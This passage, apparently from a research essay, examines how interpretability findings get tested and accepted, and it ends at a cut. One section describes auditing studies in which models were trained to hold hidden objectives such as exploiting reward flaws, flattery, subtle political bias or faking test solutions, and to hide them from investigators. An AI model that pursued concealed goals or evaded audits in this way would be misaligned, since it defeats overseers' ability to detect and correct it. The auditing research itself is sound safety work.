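The second finding challenged the idea that each feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write that the linear representation hypothesis was historically the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines. The belief was probably less strict than that, since some of the researchers they cite for it had already speculated about features with more dimensions.

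Engels and colleagues took the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, grouped those that pointed in similar directions, and looked at the shape that each group traced out. In GPT-2, the group for days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. So did the group for months. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day $d$ sits at about

$$x = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right), \qquad y = \sin\left(\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

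These two coordinates aren't separate features, because each restricts the other. If $x$ is 1, $y$ has to be 0. Engels and colleagues define a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Real data satisfy this definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups by how close each came to meeting it. The days ranked 9th and the months 28th.

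Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the model's internal value for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that value with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire value. They concluded that the circles were "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". On the circle, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

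The paper by Engels and colleagues seems to have been well received. An early version started a discussion among interpretability researchers about the difference between nonlinear features and linear features with several dimensions. Engels and colleagues say this discussion produced a consensus on what the linear representation hypothesis means, and they clarified their claim to match. ICLR published the paper in 2025.

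Two follow-ups in 2026 confirmed that the circles exist but cast doubt on what they do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway round the circle of months as one would expect.

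The evidence comes from moving internal values between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues took the values that hold the sum in "6+8=" and put them into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they took the values from "six months after August" and put them into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. For some months questions it got wrong, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. On wrongly answered questions like "twenty months after October", the transplant produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

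These results are compatible with the earlier experiment. Moving "Monday" around the circle can change the answer because later layers read the day from it, even if they calculate the answer some other way. Feucht and colleagues found the sum at layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They studied only Llama 3.1, though, so Mistral 7B might still calculate on the circle.

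In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days mean anything. They moved the internal value for a day around the circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between, as if the model were switching from one day to the next.

They also reproduced the shifts that had suggested continuous time, but the shifts were small. Stating a clock time moved a day at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing Wednesday halfway to Thursday changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does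 represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the internal value usually moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of them, rather than into the gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand why some regions are less sensitive than others, and that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete. The original definition of a multi-dimensional feature did not require continuity, so the central claim that some features are not one-dimensional still holds. But it's unclear how widely that claim applies, because Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret and weren't sure why.

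### A patch that works for the wrong reason

The third case concerns a method. By 2023, researchers were extending activation patching from whole components to single directions within them. If patching one direction changed the model's answer as predicted, they took this as evidence that the direction carried the feature. Some used distributed alignment search to find such directions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. If $\mathbf{a}_A$ and $\mathbf{a}_B$ are the internal values on sentences A and B, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, the patch changes $\mathbf{a}_B$ to

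$$\mathbf{a}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Suppose the internal value has two coordinates. The first differs between sentences A and B, but no later part of the network uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both sentences, so A gives $(1, 0)$ and B gives $(-1, 0)$. Neither coordinate explains why the model answers A and B differently, and patching either one alone doesn't change the answer.

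Now patch along the diagonal, $\mathbf{v} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The values along $\mathbf{v}$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for B, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched value is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, though it wasn't 1 on either sentence, and the model's answer changes. A researcher would think she had found the feature, but she had switched on a normally dormant pathway.

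Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this on the Mary task, in an MLP layer that barely contributes to the published circuit. This part of their argument relies on the circuit, an accepted finding, being right about that layer. If it were wrong, the direction might be real. They also considered the possibility that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out, but thought it unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components has such a direction.

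They didn't reject the method altogether. On the same task, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Further experiments supported that direction. They argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion.

Atticus Geiger, who had led the development of distributed alignment search, co-wrote a reply with Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in early 2024. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated the method. They also said the critique had pushed the field forward.

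The dispute is not fully settled. The illusion is certainly possible, since anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is hard to tell how often it misleads researchers because nobody knows which directions ordinary language models really use. Distributed alignment search remains in use and did best of the methods compared earlier on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Feucht and colleagues applied it to the residual stream in their study of calendar arithmetic, then tested the result by moving sums between tasks. A dormant pathway would be unlikely to pass that second test so consistently.

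This dispute shows little sign that consensus held back the criticism. The critics challenged a method in current use, and its developers replied publicly within months.

### Two explanations of the same network

In the fourth case, two research teams studied almost identical networks and came to different conclusions. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. The networks had learned to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in order. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group, and combining two of them is group multiplication.

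Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built on earlier work about a simpler group, addition on a clock. Each hour corresponds to a rotation, and adding hours means doing one rotation after another. A network can add $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $n$ hours by giving each possible answer $c$ the score

$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. The score for 2 is $2\cos(2\pi) = 2$, the highest possible, while its neighbours 1 and 3 each get about 1.73.

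Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do the same with any group. Matrices can represent shuffles as well as rotations, and multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. This was a natural extension of the explanation for clocks, so most people who knew that work would probably have expected it.

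The evidence for the theory was good. Two of the patterns it predicted in the network's output scores accounted for 84.8% of the variation in those scores, and keeping only these two reduced the network's loss on test data by 70%. Removing the parts that should be essential under the theory destroyed the network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Instead, they found neurons that detect simple properties of the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the first card to fifth place.

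The card ends up in fifth place after both shuffles if the first shuffle moves it to the place that the second shuffle sends to fifth. In Stander and colleagues' simplified example, a neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracts one place's value from the other's. The result is zero exactly when the places match. If the first shuffle moves the card to second place and the second shuffle sends fourth place to fifth, the result is $2 - (-2) = 4$, so the card does not end up in fifth place. There are 25 such questions, one for each card and final place, and the answers together identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that move a given card to a given place a coset.

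A neuron of this type outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish negative sums from zero. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would work even better if every neuron output the absolute value of its sum. When they made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the remaining loss fell sharply. They say the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

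They also examined each piece of evidence for the rival explanation. They agreed that the output scores contained the predicted patterns, but showed mathematically that counting shared cosets would produce such patterns too. They couldn't reproduce the finding that the network looks up and multiplies matrices.

The reception of this work doesn't suggest that anyone tried to protect the earlier result. ICML published the original paper in 2023 and the critique in 2024. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

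### Comparing explanations by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both groups had seen part of the same structure. It is easiest to picture with four cards, one at each corner of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces). Every reordering of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. A matrix describes how the whole shape moves, and the cosets describe which corner goes where. With five cards, the shape has five corners and exists in four dimensions.

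Their account also explained why networks learn some families of matrices more often than others of the same size, which had puzzled the first group. Wu and colleagues showed that one common family moves a set of 5 points, so the network needs only 25 neurons to use it. A rarer family of the same size needs at least 10 points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

A more complete explanation isn't necessarily correct, so Wu and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on which explanation people found convincing. They used a method, introduced by Gross and colleagues earlier in 2024, for turning an explanation into a proof that the network is at least, say, 95% accurate. Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles always gives the exact accuracy, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less calculation, just as someone who understands multiplication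 doesn't need to check every entry in a times table.

The proof has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin $M$, which is how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong answer's. Under the new explanation, the margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so one calculation is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit $D$ on how much of this margin the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
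4. Count the pairs where $M$ is greater than $D$. The real network must get all of these right.

$$\text{guaranteed accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } M > D}{14{,}400}$$

For example, if the idealised network's margin is 10 and the real network can lose at most 4 of it, the right answer still wins by at least 6. If the real network could lose 12, the right answer isn't guaranteed for that pair, even if the network does give it.

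The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because step 3 measures how far the real network is from the idealised one. If the explanation is badly wrong, $D$ will be large and the guarantee will be low. The result doesn't depend on how many researchers believe the explanation or whether it resembles earlier work.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. Using the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest, so the average is misleading. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

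Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their own explanation gave a poor guarantee and found that many did not work the way the explanation describes. For example, some lacked neurons that it requires. Among the 55 networks without a known discrepancy, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The team therefore claims to understand only about half of the networks, though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier groups had observed in individual neurons.

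A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues point out. The coset explanation is partly right, but it leaves many of the network's numbers unspecified, and the proof has to allow for the worst case for each of them. A clumsy translation of an explanation into a proof will also give a low guarantee, and Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for both their own explanation and the rival one. The rivals can respond by finding a better proof, whose higher guarantee would hold whatever anyone thinks of it.

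Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset method as described, and the results still fit the coset explanation. The interventions could have shown that this explanation was wrong, but passing results were only modest evidence that it was right.

Proofs of this kind are so far practical only for very small networks. Nobody can list every possible input to a large language model, and researchers don't understand any such model well enough to build an idealised version of it.

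### Findings that leave no record

None of these four cases shows signs that consensus kept a true finding out of view for long. The Othello paper's mistake went uncorrected for about a year, and the two explanations of group multiplication were reconciled in less than two. Resistance to the findings also seems to have been mild. But the cases are a poor sample, so they are weak evidence that interpretability researchers treat surprising results well.

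The list includes only findings that were made public and that other researchers were interested enough to test. It leaves out any correct finding that was abandoned after reviewers rejected it, and any odd result that a researcher assumed was a bug and didn't pursue.

Collecting famous stories of rejected work creates the opposite problem. Suppose researchers make 100 true, surprising discoveries. Reviewers accept 80 without trouble and reject 20. The researchers give up on 18 of the rejected discoveries, and the other two are eventually vindicated.

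An invented example shows how the same history can support very different estimates of how often discoveries meet resistance. Suppose the true figure is 20%. Someone who searches the published record finds 82 discoveries, of which two, or about 2%, met resistance. Someone who collects well-known stories might find only five, those same two and three that were accepted easily, and conclude that the figure is 40%.

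The 18 lost discoveries would also be hard to recognise. Telling them apart from the many abandoned claims that were false would take months, and few people have a reason to do that work.

The four cases are unusual in other ways. In the Othello and shuffling studies, the rules determine the correct board or product, which made it much easier to test rival explanations. The dispute about patching is the least settled of the four, and it involves ordinary language models, where no such answer exists. Nanda is an author of papers in three of the cases, so those three don't show how the field would treat an equally surprising claim from someone unknown.

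A fairer sample would select claims without regard to what later happened to them. For example, researchers could draw interpretability papers at random from ICLR's public archive, including rejected ones, and rerun the main experiments. This would give an estimate of how many rejected claims were true, which a comparison of review scores can't provide. It would still miss findings that nobody submitted.

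## Which tests can confirm a finding that nobody expected?

Rerunning a rejected paper's experiments shows whether the results repeat, but not whether the paper explains them correctly. Checking the explanation requires a test whose outcome depends on the network, not on what people think of the claim. Two such tests are swapping the weights of two attention heads and turning the explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy, though researchers also use others that apply more widely.

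### Networks with a built-in circuit

A finding is easiest to check when somebody already knows the answer. Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can run a circuit-finding method on that transformer and compare the result with the program. If the method reports a connection that the program doesn't use, the method is wrong, even if many other methods report the same connection.

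Tracr's networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made a more realistic test by training 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a planned algorithm to a component of the network, then trained the network on three objectives at once.

1. The network has to give the right answers.
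2. When they replace an assigned component's value with its value from another input, the output has to change just as the algorithm's output would if someone replaced the result of that step.
3. When they do the same to a component with no assigned step, the output must not change.

An earlier version of this training lacked the third requirement. Its networks gave the right answers and responded correctly to the swaps, but components outside the planned circuit still affected the output. The answer key was therefore wrong, even though the researchers had built the networks.

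Two methods for finding circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing, looked about equally good when researchers scored them against hand-found circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, while subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off. On 16 of the networks with planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that these networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, so its poor score may partly be a side effect of the planting.

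Planted circuits test a method rather than a particular finding. If a method recovers strange circuits from networks whose circuits are already known, its surprising results on GPT-2 small deserve more trust. However, the planted circuits aren't very strange. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs behind them, 59 came from an existing collection, and the last is a simplified version of the Mary circuit. Each network also performs only one task. Training might produce mechanisms that no programmer would write, and a benchmark made of readable programs can't show whether a method would find them.

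### Looking for a hidden behaviour

In a blind auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and another group tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. Three of the four teams found the objective. Such games are expensive, and nobody can play the same game twice, because the players learn the answer.

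Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent, which they could run repeatedly. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess in one of two ways, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A language model then decided whether any guess matched the planted behaviour.

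With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or change internal values helped on some models. For example, a sparse autoencoder raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model sceptical of AI regulation. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

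Some of the failures show that an investigator can have the evidence for a finding and still miss it because of what they expect. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy, a much more familiar problem. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked generic coding questions instead of checking whether the model was faking solutions to the tests.

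Even with this answer key, an agent might get no credit for finding a real problem, because Llama 3.3 had quirks before anyone planted any, and those aren't on the list. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal values, whereas a behaviour that arises in ordinary training could be more spread out.

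### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should compare with what the same method finds where there is nothing to find. They run the method on the real network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then run it on $B$ copies with random weights and count how many score at least as well:

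$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies scoring at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network's score, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes at every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A third set of probes, on Pythia-160M, predicted the locations of places from their names and beat the baseline in the final layers.

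The test applies the same standard to expected and unexpected claims. Few people would be surprised that BERT represents whether a review is positive, but the usual evidence for this failed the test. That failure doesn't mean the information is absent, because the test measures what training added, and some of the information is already in the words themselves.

Researchers can also randomise less of the network. In the test on place names, the copies kept Pythia's learned representation of each word, and only the layers above it were randomised. Randomising the whole network would test a different question and might give a different answer, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which baseline they chose. Beating any of these baselines shows only that the method has picked up something the network learned. The proposed explanation of it could still be wrong.

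### A prediction about head 9.9

A more demanding test is to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. A suitable claim is the one that Haklay and colleagues' AI agent made about head 9.9, that it copies the names of people but not of companies. A researcher could test it like this:

1. Write 200 new sentences about people and 200 about companies, such as "When Google and Tesla opened talks, Tesla made an offer to". Check that the model usually prefers the right name in both sets. If it can't do the task with companies, the test can't go ahead.
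2. Replace what head 9.9 sends directly to the output with what it sends when the sentence contains unrelated names of the same kind. Hold all the other heads at their original values, so that the backup heads can't take over.
3. Measure the share of the model's preference for the right name that disappears, then divide the share for companies by the share for people.
4. Before running anything, decide that a ratio below 0.2 supports the new claim, a ratio above 0.5 refutes it, and anything in between settles nothing.

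Suppose that the preference falls from 3.5 to 2.1 on sentences about people, a loss of 40%, and from 2.0 to 1.9 on sentences about companies, a loss of 5%. The ratio is 0.125, so the claim passes. If the preference for the right company had fallen from 2.0 to 1.3 instead, the loss would have been 35% and the ratio 0.875, and the researcher would have had to give up the claim. (All of these numbers are invented.)

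Fixing the claim and the thresholds before retesting guards against chance findings. If a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for an odd pattern, and the test has a 5% false positive rate, about seven heads will pass by chance. On average, fewer than one of those seven will pass again on fresh sentences.

A correct prediction can still have the wrong explanation. Head 9.9 might respond to words that are common as first names, whatever they refer to in the sentence. The researcher could check this with words that can name a person or a company, such as "Ford" and "Chase", by putting the same pair into a sentence about a merger and one about a dinner. The intervention can also mislead, for example when a patch activates a dormant pathway. Some claims lead to the same predictions as the accepted account, so this kind of test can't decide between the two.

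### Teaching grandmasters something new

If a finding is real, people may be able to use it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal values and used two filters to choose which ones to teach.

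The first filter was whether another program could learn the idea. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the ideas. The second filter was novelty. They tried to rebuild each direction from internal values recorded on human games, then from values recorded on AlphaZero's own games, and compared the errors:

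$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

They kept an idea only if this score was positive for every number of building blocks they allowed, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining ideas. An idea that human games expressed just as well would have failed, so a finding had to be unfamiliar to pass this test.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on three or four ideas each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report work out as follows:

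| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward only to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square, and called AlphaZero's version "clever" after seeing it.

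The four players' improvement is encouraging but thin evidence. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Nobody took both tests without seeing the solutions in between, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular ideas. A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, though its game results had already shown that it was a strong player.

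Most findings about language models can't be tested against an outcome like winning at chess. People can learn something useful from an explanation that misdescribes the network, and a correct finding about how GPT-2 small handles commas might never help anybody do anything.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

Rival claims can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in a network small enough to check completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

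An exhaustive search of the network's possible circuits found 85 that gave perfect answers with everything else removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping values had exactly the predicted effect. It found 159, including some for each algorithm.

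Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that language models have fewer too, since they have to do many things with the same components. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

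More varied interventions can rule out some rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either component is 1. Circuits with only $A$, only $B$, or both all give the right output for either value of $X$. But if $A$ is set to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real output becomes 1 and the circuit with only $B$ wrongly predicts 0, which rules it out. Doing the same to $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$. The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small are a messier version of this example, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits there.

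Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that works. Uniqueness matters more in a dispute over a surprising finding. If the published circuit and a new one both pass the tests, the published circuit's success is no evidence against the new one. Reviewers may then choose the one they already know.

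### Maps that fit any algorithm

Some tests are so flexible that nothing can fail them. Distributed alignment search rotates a network's internal values and measures how often swapping some of the new coordinates changes the output as an algorithm predicts. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of a match between network and algorithm also allows maps of any complexity.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if there is no limit on a map's complexity, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some map will give a perfect score. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network also solves the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still produce every output. If a layer preserves the whole input, a complex enough map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's answer, and set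 internal values that lead to it, so the map does the computation that researchers credit to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models implement a simple algorithm for the Mary task. A flexible map scored almost perfectly even on a 410-million-parameter model with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model had finished training.

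Allowing only linear maps would prevent a map from scoring well just because it is flexible, but the test would then assume the linear representation hypothesis, and a feature stored in some other way would fail. Comparing the trained network with a random one avoids part of this problem. If a flexible map scores 100% on both, the score is worthless, but a much higher score on the trained network is evidence even though the map isn't linear.

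### Circuits that depend on the examples

Researchers find a circuit by running a model on a set of examples, and a slightly different set can give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuit markedly. The choice of examples might therefore explain why a surprising component appeared, or why the published circuit lacks it.

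Their remedy is to delete examples at random, find the circuit again, and repeat this many times. They keep a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and leave it out if the runs are too divided. If each run deletes each example with probability $p$, the decision to keep a component is guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

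additions, removals or replacements of examples. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 4. The resulting circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

Stability is evidence that a finding isn't an accident, but a method with a systematic flaw will make the same mistake every time. The procedure can also discard a component that matters. Suppose a head matters in only 2 of 100 sentences, and the circuit includes it whenever at least one of them remains. With 90% of the sentences deleted, that happens in 19% of runs, so the procedure leaves the head out. A mechanism for rare cases is the kind of finding that nobody expects, and detecting it would take a set of examples chosen to contain more of those cases.

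### Choosing the criterion

Different measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One is comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed (a larger fall is better). Another is sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those words remain (a smaller fall is better).

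Suppose a model is 90% confident that the review "not good, rather dull" is negative, and two explanations each highlight one word:

| Highlighted word | Confidence with only this word | Confidence without it | Fall for sufficiency | Fall for comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 10 points |
| "not" | 50% | 30% | 40 points | 60 points |

"Dull" scores higher on sufficiency, and "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both measures are based on the model's behavior, and both results are correct. "Dull" is enough to support the answer, but the answer depends more heavily on "not".

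Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until people decide what the explanation is supposed to claim. Sometimes the setting helps them decide. For example, American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the rules and purposes of those notices narrow down what a good explanation would be. The analysis covers explanations that score or select parts of an input. It doesn't cover circuits, but circuit researchers face a similar choice between rewarding a circuit for performing well and for matching the full model. They have no regulation to consult, so they will probably use whatever measure their colleagues use.

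Agreeing on a criterion is also a form of consensus, but a less harmful one, because a shared criterion can still admit a circuit that nobody has seen before. It can, however, exclude a whole type of finding. For example, linear maps miss information stored in other ways, and stability checks exclude mechanisms for rare cases. Researchers who all use the same criterion may never notice what it excludes.

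Researchers can also choose a criterion because it favours their own explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent this and only requires researchers to report their choice. Choosing the criterion before seeing the results would prevent most of this bias. Researchers can also test criteria on networks with planted circuits. A criterion that ranks the known circuit below a false one is a poor choice, at least for networks of that kind.

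It also helps to test the accepted explanation the same way as the new one. Published circuits often became standard before the newer tests existed, and some might fail them. If both explanations pass, a reviewer who still prefers the old one needs another reason, such as independent evidence that makes the new claim unlikely.

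## How can reviewers and venues reward well-supported dissent?

Reviewers may reject a surprising finding even if it has passed every test in the paper. A journal or conference can't do much about what its reviewers believe, but it decides how to combine their scores, and that choice alone can change whether the paper is accepted.

### One convinced reviewer

Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6.5 out of 10. A paper that disputes a well-known circuit gets 9, 8 and 2, and a paper that extends the same circuit gets 7, 7 and 6. The averages are 6.33 and 6.67, so the conference accepts only the second paper, although none of its reviewers was very enthusiastic. If the conference instead accepted any paper that one reviewer was willing to champion, the first would probably get in and the second would not.

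The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant proposals mainly by their average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would do the same. They showed biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants summaries of real projects, each with 30 invented reviewer scores, and asked them to rank the projects for funding. On average, participants would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower if the variance, which measures how much the reviewers disagreed, was 1 higher. As a rule for accepting papers, that would be

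$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{mean} + 0.1 \times \text{variance}$$

The disputed paper has a variance of 9.6 and an adjusted score of 7.3, while the other paper has a variance of 0.2 and an adjusted score of 6.7, so the disputed paper moves ahead. In practice the effect would be smaller. When Carson and colleagues applied the participants' preferences to four sets of project scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed. When they used the preferences of researchers who worked close to a project's topic, 10% changed, because those researchers were keener on disputed projects. The experiment measured scientists' preferences, not whether disputed projects turn out better.

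This rule also reduces the effect of the lowest score. If the third reviewer gives the disputed paper a 1 instead of a 2, the mean falls but the variance rises, so the adjusted score stays at 7.3. The rule therefore protects the paper both from a reviewer who objects only because they dislike the conclusion and from one who has found a fatal error.

A champion rule requires more commitment from a reviewer than giving a high score does. The Villum Foundation in Denmark uses one in a grant programme for unconventional ideas. Its *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes how three panel members independently rate each anonymous proposal and can each cast a single decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. Its review form (Villum Foundation, 2022) requires a written comment with the vote, which others can check.

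There is little evidence yet on whether such votes pick good projects. Few proposals win only because of them, so Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, expects a quantitative evaluation to need many years of data. Reviewers who vote before seeing other opinions may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway, while those who vote after the discussion may be afraid to support a proposal that everybody else dislikes. Reviewers could also use the vote to help a friend. Hiding applicants' names makes this harder, though reviewers in a small field can often guess who applied.

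A champion rule doesn't help a paper that no reviewer likes overall. Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied evaluators at a large drug company who scored projects on five attributes and then compared them head to head. The evaluators penalised projects they had scored high on some attributes and low on others. A reviewer could easily do the same to a paper that is important but hard to believe.

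### Drawing lots

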